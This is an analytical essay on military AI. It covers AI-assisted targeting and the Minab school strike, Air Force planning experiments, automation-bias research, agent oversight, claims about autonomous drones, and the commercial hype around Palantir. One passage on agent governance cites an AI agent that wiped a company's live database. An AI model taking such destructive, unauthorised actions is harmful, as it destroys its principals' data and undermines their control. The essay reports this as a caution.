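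AI may still have made the failure more likely. Klare reports that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment said the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was human error and that new technology was probably not to blame. Both accounts could be true if software copied an old entry onto a new list and people approved it because they trusted the list. This would also fit Bloomberg's report of excessive trust in AI.

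Hitting targets faster also makes rare mistakes more frequent, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose one target in 1,000 depends on an outdated record that nobody catches. An air force that hits 100 targets a day would make this mistake about every ten days, while one that hits 1,000 a day would make it about once a day. To make no more mistakes than the slower air force, the faster one would have to cut its error rate to one in 10,000.

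The most likely explanation is therefore that old data put the school on the list and poor checking kept it there, with AI making poor checking easier. The main uncertainty is how much AI contributed. The Associated Press (2026) quoted an official as saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school site. Investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official told CNN that the release was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the findings published, but the review was still unreleased in September. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a person or a program put the school on the final list, or what the officer who approved the strike could see.

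### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI argue that better data and faster analysis make attacks more precise. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Minab supports this view. Software that routinely checked new satellite images against the target database could have flagged the wall, and a language model with access to every system might have found the analyst's note. People do this work slowly and often badly. In the Pentagon's data, human analysts were still wrong 16 percent of the time.

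However, Palantir's reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures, and the evidence from Somalia, Iraq and Gaza doesn't support the claim. Hudson accepts that AI could in principle make strikes more precise, but argues that precision depends on how old the data are and whether people have time to challenge the result. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and officials at Minab reportedly didn't.

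People also disagree about how accurate AI would have to be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that governments haven't agreed on an acceptable level of risk for AI, as they did for nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to approve a system just because it matches an analyst's score. But armies can't find out whether AI reduces harm without comparing it with the people who would otherwise do the work. A tool with a 10 percent error rate would still save lives if people working without it made twice as many mistakes.

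AI could also reduce harm by giving people more time to check targets. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. If Maven really lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, an army could add those 125 checkers and still need far fewer than 2,000 people. The United States instead cut the office that protects civilians before a campaign that hit 1,000 targets on its first day.

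## Do AI planning tools help commanders make better decisions?

Armies now use AI to draft plans, a large part of a headquarters' work, as well as to find targets. In US Air Force experiments, software produced plans in seconds, while trained people took more than 15 minutes, and in one experiment the best program also made far fewer mistakes. These results show that AI can do part of a staff officer's job. They are much weaker evidence that it improves commanders' decisions in war, because the Air Force scored the plans on whether they could work, a lower standard than whether they would beat an enemy.

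### What a staff does

No commander can personally keep track of the enemy, the terrain, the fuel and the condition of every unit, so a headquarters staff divides the work. Intelligence officers follow the enemy, operations officers follow friendly units and logistics officers follow supplies. Each section keeps a "running estimate", an up-to-date assessment that ends in advice, such as whether there is enough fuel to attack on Thursday. The staff then draft several plans, called courses of action, and the commander picks one. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes the running estimate as the basic unit of staff work and reports that, according to the US Army, commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need.

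Software, including the language models in Maven, now does some of this work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents, or programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but don't select or strike targets themselves. In August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, for document-heavy planning and logistics work.

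### The Nellis experiments

The US Air Force has published unusually specific results from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A squadron at Nellis Air Force Base hosts them, mostly at an unclassified site in nearby Las Vegas. In each round, several companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks building tools alongside air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

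| Round | Task for the software | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | List the possible actions against, or in support of, something on the map | Crews decided seven times faster | Errors about as common as people's |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | "On par" with people, but some plans unworkable |
| September 2025 | Draft complete plans | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
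| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one captain's estimate | Analysis still under way in mid-2026 |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first round, in which crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. They produced three times as many valid solutions with the software, but some of the gain may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the software first would have shown how much. A research team working for the Australian Army Research Centre had a similar problem in a pilot study on AI and battlefield decisions, and afterward recommended experiments with tighter controls on other factors that could affect the result.

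The July results were mixed. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Major General Robert Claude, who helps to lead the programme, told reporters that not all of the plans would work, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor may not detect the target.

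Invalid recommendations use up some of the time that the software saves, because an officer has to find them. In one case 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, though Henley reports that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. At the 70 percent rate, about three plans in ten won't work. If each plan takes two minutes to check, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the human crews needed to write three plans. Human plans should be checked too, but people usually know which parts of their own plan they were unsure about.

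### The 97 percent result

The tasks in the September round were harder. Six companies and one military team built tools for American, Canadian and British crews, who had to plan tasks such as carrying out an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy ship. A plan for a bomber, for example, has to cover its route, refuelling, reconnaissance and the suppression of enemy air defences. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

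That compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical human crews. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the company behind the 97 percent had done a lot of preparation, standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and converting the written guidance into a form its program could use. A headquarters in a war would have to keep doing that work as the data changed.

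The human score may be unusually low for several reasons. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that the organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because real performance data are classified, everybody worked from substitute data and had about 20 pages to read beforehand. People forgot or misremembered some of this material, unlike the best tools. The comparison is still partly fair, since a real war would also overwhelm people with unfamiliar information.

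A commander also needs only one good plan. If 48 percent of a crew's plans are viable and it writes three, the chance that at least one is viable is 86 percent, compared with 97 percent for a single plan from the best tool. The tool's lead shrinks from 49 percentage points to 11, which still matters. This assumes that the flaws in the three plans are unrelated and that the commander can recognise a viable one.

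Viability is a limited test, because a plan counts as viable if it could work with the available fuel, forces and time, even if an enemy who guesses the bomber's route could defeat it. The simulation also handled weather only in part. Organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand, so the tools may not have faced the kind of problem they had mishandled in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that, after a further round in July 2026, Ohlund said the experiments were moving "beyond simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but it gives no performance figures.

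Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the September round, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that still needed work. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The May 2026 round was a step towards that, because it linked tools from different companies into one process. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the organisers saw the number and quality of plans rise sharply in the second week. They credited the developers' quick changes to the software, though the crews had also had a week to practise.

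### Cheap prediction, scarce judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), the best-known case against expecting AI to replace commanders, argues that AI makes people more important in war.

One way to analyze a decision is to divide it into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank or which route will be quickest. Judgment means deciding what matters most, such as whether holding a bridge for a day is worth 20 lives. Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce, so an army that uses it to make many more of them needs more good data and more people to decide how to act on the results. The exception is a task where people can specify in advance exactly what should happen in each case, because a machine can then apply one human judgment thousands of times.

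Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sort military tasks in this way:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

The Nellis results support the data half of the argument. The tool whose developers had prepared their data most thoroughly did best, and the infrared weapon in the cloud is an example of a program leaving out a relevant fact. This fits CSET's finding that access to data is the main obstacle.

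The results fit the half about judgment less well. Goldfarb and Lindsay put planning among the tasks where people have to guide the machine, yet one program beat people at it by a wide margin. This is probably because the organisers had already supplied much of the judgment. They gave everyone the commander's intent and the probability that each missile or jammer would work. That moved the task towards the top-left corner of the table, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do well.

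Newer AI is a bigger problem for the theory. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about systems that classify and forecast, but language models can also read a commander's intent in ordinary prose and work out what it implies for a case nobody specified in advance. Armies may therefore be able to automate more decisions than the table suggests. But a model that can infer a commander's goals still can't settle what those goals should be. American officials gave differing accounts of their aims in the war against Iran, and a better draft of the plan wouldn't have resolved those differences.

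Goldfarb and Lindsay also predicted that a clever enemy would change the problem instead of competing where AI is strong, and that wars involving AI could drag on without a clear result. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz fits both predictions, but this is only modest support because weaker countries have always avoided fighting on a stronger enemy's terms. Their prediction that armies would need more and more skilled people has held up worst, since a team of about 20 using Maven matched a far larger targeting cell from 2003. This is still consistent with their theory if the work moved to engineers and data specialists outside the cell.

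In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Joel Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve planning and short-term forecasts but not to prevent surprise attacks, because enemies hide or fake the relevant data and politicians distort intelligence.

### Too much trust, or too little

If people have to supply the judgment, the results depend on how they treat the machine's advice. They may rely on it more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject it when the evidence favours it (algorithm aversion).

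*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice from human analysts and AI programs, using about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, after participants answered, a supposed teammate suggested an answer and they could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI program, whether it was fully trained or still in training, and whether its suggestion was right.

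Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The design implies that the teammate's suggestions were right about half the time. If so, the teammate disagreed with the participant in about half of the rounds, and participants switched to the teammate's answer in nearly half of those. They switched most often when the teammate was a fully trained human. When the teammate was still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human.

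People's chance of switching to match the AI also varied with their familiarity with AI. It was 19 percent for the least familiar, 29 percent for the moderately familiar and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more understand its limits. If that is right, a one-day course on AI could make officers' decisions worse. But the researchers didn't assign people their level of knowledge, so some other trait of the middle group might explain the difference.

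Switching isn't always a mistake, either. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They made the right choice nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for those with the least.

*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with similar members of the public. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken chatbot, according to Defense One. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's curve, since the cadets would be towards its better-informed end. West Point had made AI a special academic focus, but teaching may not fully explain the results, because the academy also selects its students carefully.

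The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the software, the opposite of what many critics of AI targeting fear. Their distrust was especially strong when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the software's recommendations reduced the distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

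That finding seems to conflict with the Israeli officer who told +972 that he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Both could be accurate, because someone in an experiment doesn't have a queue of targets waiting or a commander who has already approved the system. The experiment suggests that soldiers don't defer to software automatically, so if they did in Gaza, pressure and orders may have been the reason.

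It is also unclear how much of the distrust was a mistake. A soldier who rejects a strike because it would kill many civilians may fully trust the software's identification and still think the strike is wrong. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call that judgment. Explanations that make soldiers more willing to accept recommendations help only if the recommendations are good.

Too much trust may become the more common problem as people get used to these tools. In 2025 a Pentagon official said that fewer than 50,000 of its 3 million personnel used AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone. By May 2026 GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users, according to Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). Several participants at Nellis began as sceptics but came to trust the tools within two weeks.

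### Was speed the problem?

Software that writes a plan in under a minute saves about 18 minutes. In the Air Force's model of battle management, drafting plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take just over four hours, and the software would shorten it by about 7 percent. The gain grows as tools take over more steps, so the experiment that linked three tools matters more than another faster version of a single tool.

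The US military plans its daily air operations on an even slower cycle of 72 hours. Saving 18 minutes there would make no difference, but CSET argues that AI could help with the whole cycle, from collecting data to writing orders, which would give the military a reason to reconsider its length. CSET expects similar improvements in ammunition supply. Both are projections from case studies, which CSET uses to argue that commands should try the tools in real operations.

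Faster planning helps most when the situation changes before the staff can finish a plan. If missiles have damaged a runway and aircraft are already on their way back to it, a workable plan in one minute is more useful than a better one in 20. Faster planning helps much less in a campaign like the one against Iran, where aircraft and munitions seem to have limited the pace.

Officials do claim results from that war. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He said the question was no longer whether such tools work but how to extend them to 3 million users, and cited as evidence a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption. Those two figures measure how much people used the software. Both could rise without any battle going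 differently, and neither compares commanders' choices with and without the software.

### Agents and oversight

Agent Network goes further than the Nellis tools because it runs continuously, without waiting for an officer to set a problem. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports several doubts about it. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that language models can't reliably do tasks that need more computation than the model performs while writing its answer. This limits a single short answer, but it is a much weaker objection to agents, which can work for longer, run ordinary programs and check their results.

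Governance is a more serious concern. Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, has seen AI agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also pointed to one that had wiped a company's live database. An unnamed Pentagon intelligence security official said governing every agent would be nearly impossible. By May, users had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil. The Pentagon promises testing and oversight for Agent Network, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only ranks plans or recommends targets.

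The usual safeguard is that a person decides. Ohlund distinguishes two versions of this in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A human "in the loop" helps create the options, while a human "on the loop" makes final decisions after the computer has sorted, ranked and sequenced them. Working "on the loop" is faster, but the person may never see a good option that the computer ranked low. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan argues in a November 2026 piece for The Washington Institute that the human role needs rethinking after Iran, and that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Someone who helped build the plan is better placed to do that.

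### Smaller headquarters

AI may reduce the number of staff a headquarters needs more than it saves time. Richards and Arrington propose shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information while largely keeping the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. A smaller headquarters is easier to disperse and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to detect.

A smaller planning section that relies on AI is also more fragile. If one officer is killed, a section of 12 loses a twelfth of its people, but a section of three loses a third. A damaged network could cut off the software at the same moment. Officers also learn to judge plans partly by writing them. If software drafts every estimate, over time fewer officers will have the experience to notice that an infrared weapon won't work through cloud.

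Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to test different staff designs at one headquarters. The test should include a network outage partway through, because a small staff that relies on software is most likely to fail then.

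## What do claims about AI in war achieve, whether or not they are true?

A claim that military software is unbeatable can win funding, sell weapons or raise a share price even if the software does very little. It might also frighten an enemy, or persuade a government that a war will be easy. The financial effects are the easiest to see, though much of the growth in military AI spending came before the 2026 war against Iran. There is far less evidence that claims about AI have changed how anyone fights.

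### Who makes the claims

Companies that sell military AI have the most direct interest in these claims. In March 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg TV that people would remember the Iran campaign as the first large combat operation that technology and AI had made "substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). This is a fairly careful claim, because productivity is the best-supported part of the case for Maven. In the same interview Sankar urged the Pentagon to field 154 variants of LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone. He argued that America built 154 types of aircraft in the Second World War, of which perhaps ten mattered. Whatever its merits, that policy would mean a lot of contracts for the industry.

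Brandon Tseng, who co-founded the drone and software company Shield AI, is more open about having been wrong. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, Tseng (2026) recalls expecting in 2015 that autonomous systems would be everywhere in defence by 2035. He now expects this in 2040 to 2045, and blames slow procurement and reluctant investors. Two of the 55 investors the company met in 2015 and 2016 said yes. But this explanation also supports his argument that the Pentagon should spend more on autonomy, and it leaves out the possibility that the technology was harder to build than he thought.

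Armies at war want to reassure their own public. A former senior Israeli officer told Ahronheim (2025), in *How the IDF Rewired the Battlefield for the First AI War*, that at least 5,000 more Israeli soldiers would have died without the army's digital systems. Israel had lost about 900 soldiers by then, by its own count, so he was claiming a toll more than six times as high without those systems. His estimate covered sensors, data links and officers' tablets as well as AI, so even if it were accurate, it wouldn't show what AI contributed.

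Iran uses American claims too. In November its envoy to the United Nations alleged that the United States had used AI from Palantir and Anthropic to select some 2,000 targets in four days, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026). The number closely matches CENTCOM's total for the first 100 hours, which American officials had published as a sign of strength. Iran now cites it as evidence of a crime. Both governments benefit if people believe that AI did most of the targeting.

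Critics and journalists have incentives too, since a revolution or a scandal attracts more readers than a modest improvement in staff work. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the first day's bombing of Iran was about twice the scale of the "Shock and Awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, and attributed the difference to this being "an AI-enabled war". It didn't consider how many of the targets planners had chosen months earlier. The factor of two is still much more plausible than the tenfold increase CSIS gave.

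### The "first AI war"

Several wars have been called the first AI war. In May 2021 the Israeli military used the phrase for an 11-day operation in Gaza, and a senior intelligence officer called AI "a key component and power multiplier", according to CUFI's *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* (2021), a reprint from the Jerusalem Post. In December 2023 an expert told OPB, in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), that the next Gaza war might be the first with AI-generated targets on a large scale.

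Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Gity then described the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 as the first large conflict in which AI was indispensable (Gity (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Iran War Established a New Standard*). Two months later, Ahronheim's officer called the fighting Israel was still engaged in the first AI war. In March 2026, the commentator Nina Schick gave that title to the new war against Iran in an interview with O'Reilly (2026), in *Nina Schick*. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* did the same that month and called Ukraine "the first drone war" instead. Horowitz and Kahn gave the title to Ukraine and Iran together.

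Each claim about which war was the first AI war can be true under its own definition. Gaza in 2021 may have been the first war in which an army relied on machine learning to find many of its targets, and Iran in 2026 the first in which large numbers of staff used language models. Ynet's *The first AI war?* calls Gaza the pilot and Iran the first full-scale AI war, and *The First AI War*, from the Indian institute IDSA, similarly argues that the title is "not purely rhetorical". A commentary in Daily Sabah objects that AI entered warfare before Iran, because armies had already been refining these uses in Ukraine and Gaza. An American general had described Ukraine as Project Maven's "laboratory", according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The label is almost impossible to refute because nobody has said how much AI a war needs to qualify.

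The claims behind the label are easier to examine. Israel did find targets much faster in 2021, but AI wasn't the only reason. Noah Sylvia explains in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* that the Israeli air force used to run out of targets after a few weeks of fighting, so in 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build up a bank of targets before a war began. Hundreds of extra staff would have found more targets even without AI. In Iran, commentators applied the label while basic facts were still missing. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, published in March 2026, called it unclear how, and how much, American forces were using Maven and similar tools.

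### A killer robot in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a 548-page report on the Libyan civil war. One paragraph described how forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish help, pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The weapons it listed included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that a person can fly or that can steer itself onto a target using machine vision. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

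The paragraph drew almost no attention until the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote about it in late May. Headlines such as Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) followed within days.

The evidence was thin. Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* reported that the panel's footnote cited a single confidential source. The journalist James Vincent pointed out in The Verge that the panel never said outright that an unsupervised drone had killed anyone, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) made the same point. The panel's sentence describes what the drone could do, but not how its operators used it. Vincent's article, which appears beside the UN text in a Red Cross teaching case (Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*), also cites Jack McDonald of King's College London.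 He noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard to tell which weapon caused which casualties.

Turkey denied the story. Ismail Demir, who then ran the country's defence procurement, said that a person always gave the final order, but that Turkey could field the autonomous capability if it wanted to, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Meanwhile, the drone's maker was advertising its onboard machine learning. Turkey could therefore promote the Kargu-2 as an advanced weapon without accepting responsibility for using it autonomously. It is still unknown whether any Kargu-2 chose its own target in Libya.

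A similar claim appeared five years later in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, said that in a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in 2024, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no connection to a pilot. He said other drones then inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers" and a truck hit. This is better evidence than the Libyan footnote, because a named person described the number of drones, the result and how his colleagues checked it. But his statements are the only evidence for the deaths, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats them as unconfirmed.

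The UN panel's less famous conclusion, that Turkish technology "turned the tide" in western Libya, has held up better. The government's forces retook the western coast in April 2020 and pushed Haftar's troops away from Tripoli by early June. The panel also wrote that Haftar's units were neither trained nor motivated to defend themselves and usually fled in disarray. Biddle would expect new weapons to work well against such an enemy. Most of the technology, including remotely piloted drones, radar jammers and modern artillery, didn't need AI.

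### The drones over Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones in its 44-day war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020. Its defence ministry released dozens of videos of drones destroying tanks, guns and air defence vehicles, and many commentators concluded that drones had won the war.

Independent analysts confirmed much of the destruction from photographs and video. But a remote crew flies the TB2, so its success is weak evidence about AI. Azerbaijan also had Israeli Harop drones, which can home in on radar signals by themselves, but that kind of automation is much older than computer vision.

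Azerbaijan also had more money and more soldiers, and most of Armenia's air defences were old. In November, Azerbaijani infantry captured Shusha, the most important town in the region, after approaching through wooded mountains in weather that limited what drones could do. Calcara and co-authors studied this war and those in Libya and Syria, and concluded that drones need support from other forces and are vulnerable to competent air defences. It is unclear whether the infantry could have reached Shusha if drones hadn't first destroyed so many Armenian tanks and guns.

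### What counts as AI

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that people should avoid the term in debates about war wherever possible, because it covers so many different systems. Armies have had decision-support software since the 1970s, much of it built on hand-written rules. A modern product may combine such rules with a map, a database and a few learned models. An official who says that AI supported a strike could truthfully mean any of these parts.

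The boundary is just as vague for weapons. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any radar that switched on. Its maker calls it autonomous. If any machine that attacks without human oversight counts as an autonomous weapon, a landmine does too. A drone can follow a stored route on autopilot, lock onto a target its pilot has chosen, or search for a target itself. The press often calls all three AI drones, though they leave very different decisions to the machine.

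Relabelling can make this worse. *The Drone and AI Delusion* (Secretary of Defense Rock, 2025), published under a pseudonym, accuses companies such as Anduril of selling existing capabilities under words like "AI-enabled". One example is Anduril's Roadrunner, an interceptor that does much the same job as the Army's older Coyote. The criticism is a little harsh, because a Roadrunner that finds no target can land and be reused, but that is an advance in airframes more than in AI.

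Someone watching a drone strike can't see which software was running. As the researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Checking a claim requires the drone's logs, its code or its crew's testimony, and the people who can provide these are usually the ones making the claim. A success rate doesn't help much without that evidence. UNITED24 Media, for instance, gives Ukrainian interceptor drones success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance, but that figure is a best case, not an average, and is given without the number of launches.

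### Sceptics can be wrong too

Sylvia doubted that even Israel would let software turn raw intelligence into finished targets, because commanders didn't trust AI enough and would want several people to cross-check each target. He considered such a system far ahead of anything armies were using.

This now looks too sceptical. Sylvia was writing about the Gospel, before Israeli officers described how lightly the army had checked Lavender's lists. If the officers were right, commanders needed much less reassurance than he expected. The technical doubt also looks less justified now, given what Maven could already do in 2024.

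Sceptical assessments of terminal guidance also became outdated once Ukrainian drones began hitting moving convoys in 2026, so even accurate scepticism about military AI may not stay accurate for long.

### Budgets, sales and share prices

The Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make Maven a permanent programme, which will make it harder for a later administration to drop. In a memo quoted by CSIS, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg justified the decision by the need to keep a "data-driven decision advantage" and to connect sensors and commanders across the services. The $2.3 billion request for 2027 covers both Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another battle management system.

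The war probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Pentagon normally spends many months preparing a budget, and Palantir's Maven contract had already grown from a maximum of $480 million in 2024 to about $1.3 billion in 2025, according to Barchart's *Trump praises Palantir as Iran war highlights $1.3B Pentagon AI contract*. The Pentagon also made its commitment without a good way to measure progress. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide this effort to connect its forces and wasn't tracking progress towards specific goals.

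Palantir's shares rose 15 percent in the first week of the war, a bad week for the market as a whole (CNBC, *Palantir rallies 15% for the week as Iran war boosts prospects*). They rose again on news of Feinberg's memo (TheStreet Pro, *Back to Back Wins Reaffirm Our Bullish Palantir Stance*). An analyst at the broker Rosenblatt, quoted by MEXC, wrote that the war "regrettably underscores the value of Palantir" and raised his target price from $150 to $200. In April, President Trump wrote that the company "has proven to have great war fighting capabilities" (Business Today, *'Just ask our enemies!!!' Trump praises Palantir*, 2026). The shares reached a record high in October (Prior, *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) Stock Price Hits Record High*, 2026), although the United States still had not got what it wanted from Iran.

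Investors were betting on Palantir's future sales, which can grow whether or not a war goes well. The company's results for the first quarter of 2026, reported by the Miami Herald, also suggest that the war wasn't the main source of its growth. The 2025 column below is calculated from the growth rates.

| Palantir's US revenue | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
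| Government | $373 million | $687 million | 84% |
| Other customers | About $254 million | About $593 million | About 133% |
| Total | $627 million | $1,280 million | 104% |

Sales to the government grew quickly, but sales to everyone else grew faster. The war also began on 28 February, so it covered only the last month of the quarter.

Weapons makers advertise their products as "combat-proven", and a reputation earned in battle does seem to help sales. Poland ordered 24 TB2s, which are remotely piloted drones, in May 2021, about six months after the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. It was the first NATO country apart from Turkey to buy them. Israel's defence ministry reported arms exports of about $14.8 billion for 2024, then a record, and credited the military's performance in the war. But nearly half of that was missile and air defence, whose value buyers could judge from the Iranian missiles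 it stopped. These cases show that use in combat helps sell weapons, but not that the label "AI" does.

### Fear and overconfidence

A reputation for powerful AI might deter an attack. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, appealed to this idea in a 2025 speech in Taipei, urging engineering students to help build a high-tech deterrent against China. The hope is reasonable, but successful deterrence is hard to document because no attack happens and governments seldom publish the discussions in which they decided not to attack.

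Iran is the best available test, and it wasn't deterred. Trump wrote that America's enemies knew how good Palantir was, but Iran was still attacking ships eight months later. Its diplomats responded to American AI by denouncing it at the United Nations, which was much easier than giving up the strait. Iranian commanders may still have moved launchers more often or avoided radios because they feared the software, but American satellites and aircraft would have given them reason to do the same without AI.

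Fear mattered in Libya, where Haftar's soldiers fled from drones, but those drones were killing people, so the fear reflected a real danger. Showing that belief alone can change a battle would require an example of soldiers retreating from a weapon that didn't work.

Belief in AI could also mislead the side that holds it. O'Connor recalls that Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, about a month before the attack on Iran. The timing fits the idea that AI made American leaders overconfident, but they had plenty of other reasons for confidence, including control of the air.

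Claims about AI can also lead to the same mistake more slowly, through budgets. Secretary of Defense Rock notes that only $172 billion, about a fifth of the US defence budget, went on new equipment in 2024. Politicians who don't want to spend more will like the promise that start-ups can supply cheap, clever weapons instead. An army that accepts this promise too early could run short of ordinary munitions. The 2026 shortage of interceptors shows how damaging that could be, though nobody has shown that enthusiasm for AI caused it.

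### Blaming AI

After the strike on the school in Minab, some Democrats in Congress called for an investigation into whether the military had used Maven. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that "a lot of people have been quick to jump to blaming AI" when people had made the mistake. He had a good point in March, but later reports of excessive trust in AI mean the people he criticised weren't entirely wrong.

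Blaming software gives campaigners a stronger case for regulation and Iran a stronger accusation, and it draws attention away from the officials who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Newsweek blamed AI for betraying Trump's war in its headline on O'Connor's article, although O'Connor wrote that "not all the blame can be put on the machine". Sylvia made a similar argument about Gaza, writing that because Israeli lawyers and commanders had to approve every target, people remained responsible for civilian deaths, whoever or whatever had suggested the strikes.

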